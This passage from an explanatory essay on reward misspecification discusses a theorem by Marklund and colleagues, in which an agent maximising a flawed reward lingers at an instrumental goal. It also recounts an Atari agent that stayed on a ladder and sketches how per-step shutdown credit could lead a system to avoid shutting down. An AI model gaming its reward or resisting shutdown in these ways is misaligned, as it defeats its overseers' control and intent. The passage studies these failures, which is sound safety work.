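The instrumental goal has a high value because it is one step from the terminal goal. If β is 0.13, the flawed reward for staying at the instrumental goal is about 1.31 per step, compared with about 1.24 for completing cycles, so an agent that maximises the flawed reward never moves on. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of about 0.002 is enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst possible policy.

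They identify two features of the environment that make this possible. The agent can't visit the rewarding state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. A shelf that never runs out of batteries would fit the second description.

Such confusion can easily arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. If someone prefers a clip in which the agent ends up next to the goal, a common method treats being next to the goal as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns only the value function. They also point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained on Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

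Option-keeping can arise in the same way. Suppose people want a system to shut down, and its reward function gives some credit for each step towards shutting down. The system may then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps than by shutting down.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version for later work. It also concerns an agent that maximises a flawed reward function, which is a different problem from a learned drive. Suppose an agent trained on the true reward had somehow acquired a liking for the instrumental goal. It would lose a point for each step it stayed in that state and receive 20 the first time it moved on. Because the mistake would be large and frequent, this liking would be among the easiest for credit assignment to remove, provided the agent sometimes tried moving on. A small learned drive could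 do comparable damage mainly in a situation that was absent from training and let the agent satisfy the drive again and again.

The reply offers no protection if the reward function itself rewards gathering. Developers often add rewards for useful steps because an agent learns faster when it doesn't have to wait for the final result. A small bonus for each battery would teach the robot to collect batteries on short errands too, because doing so would no longer lower its training reward. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best.
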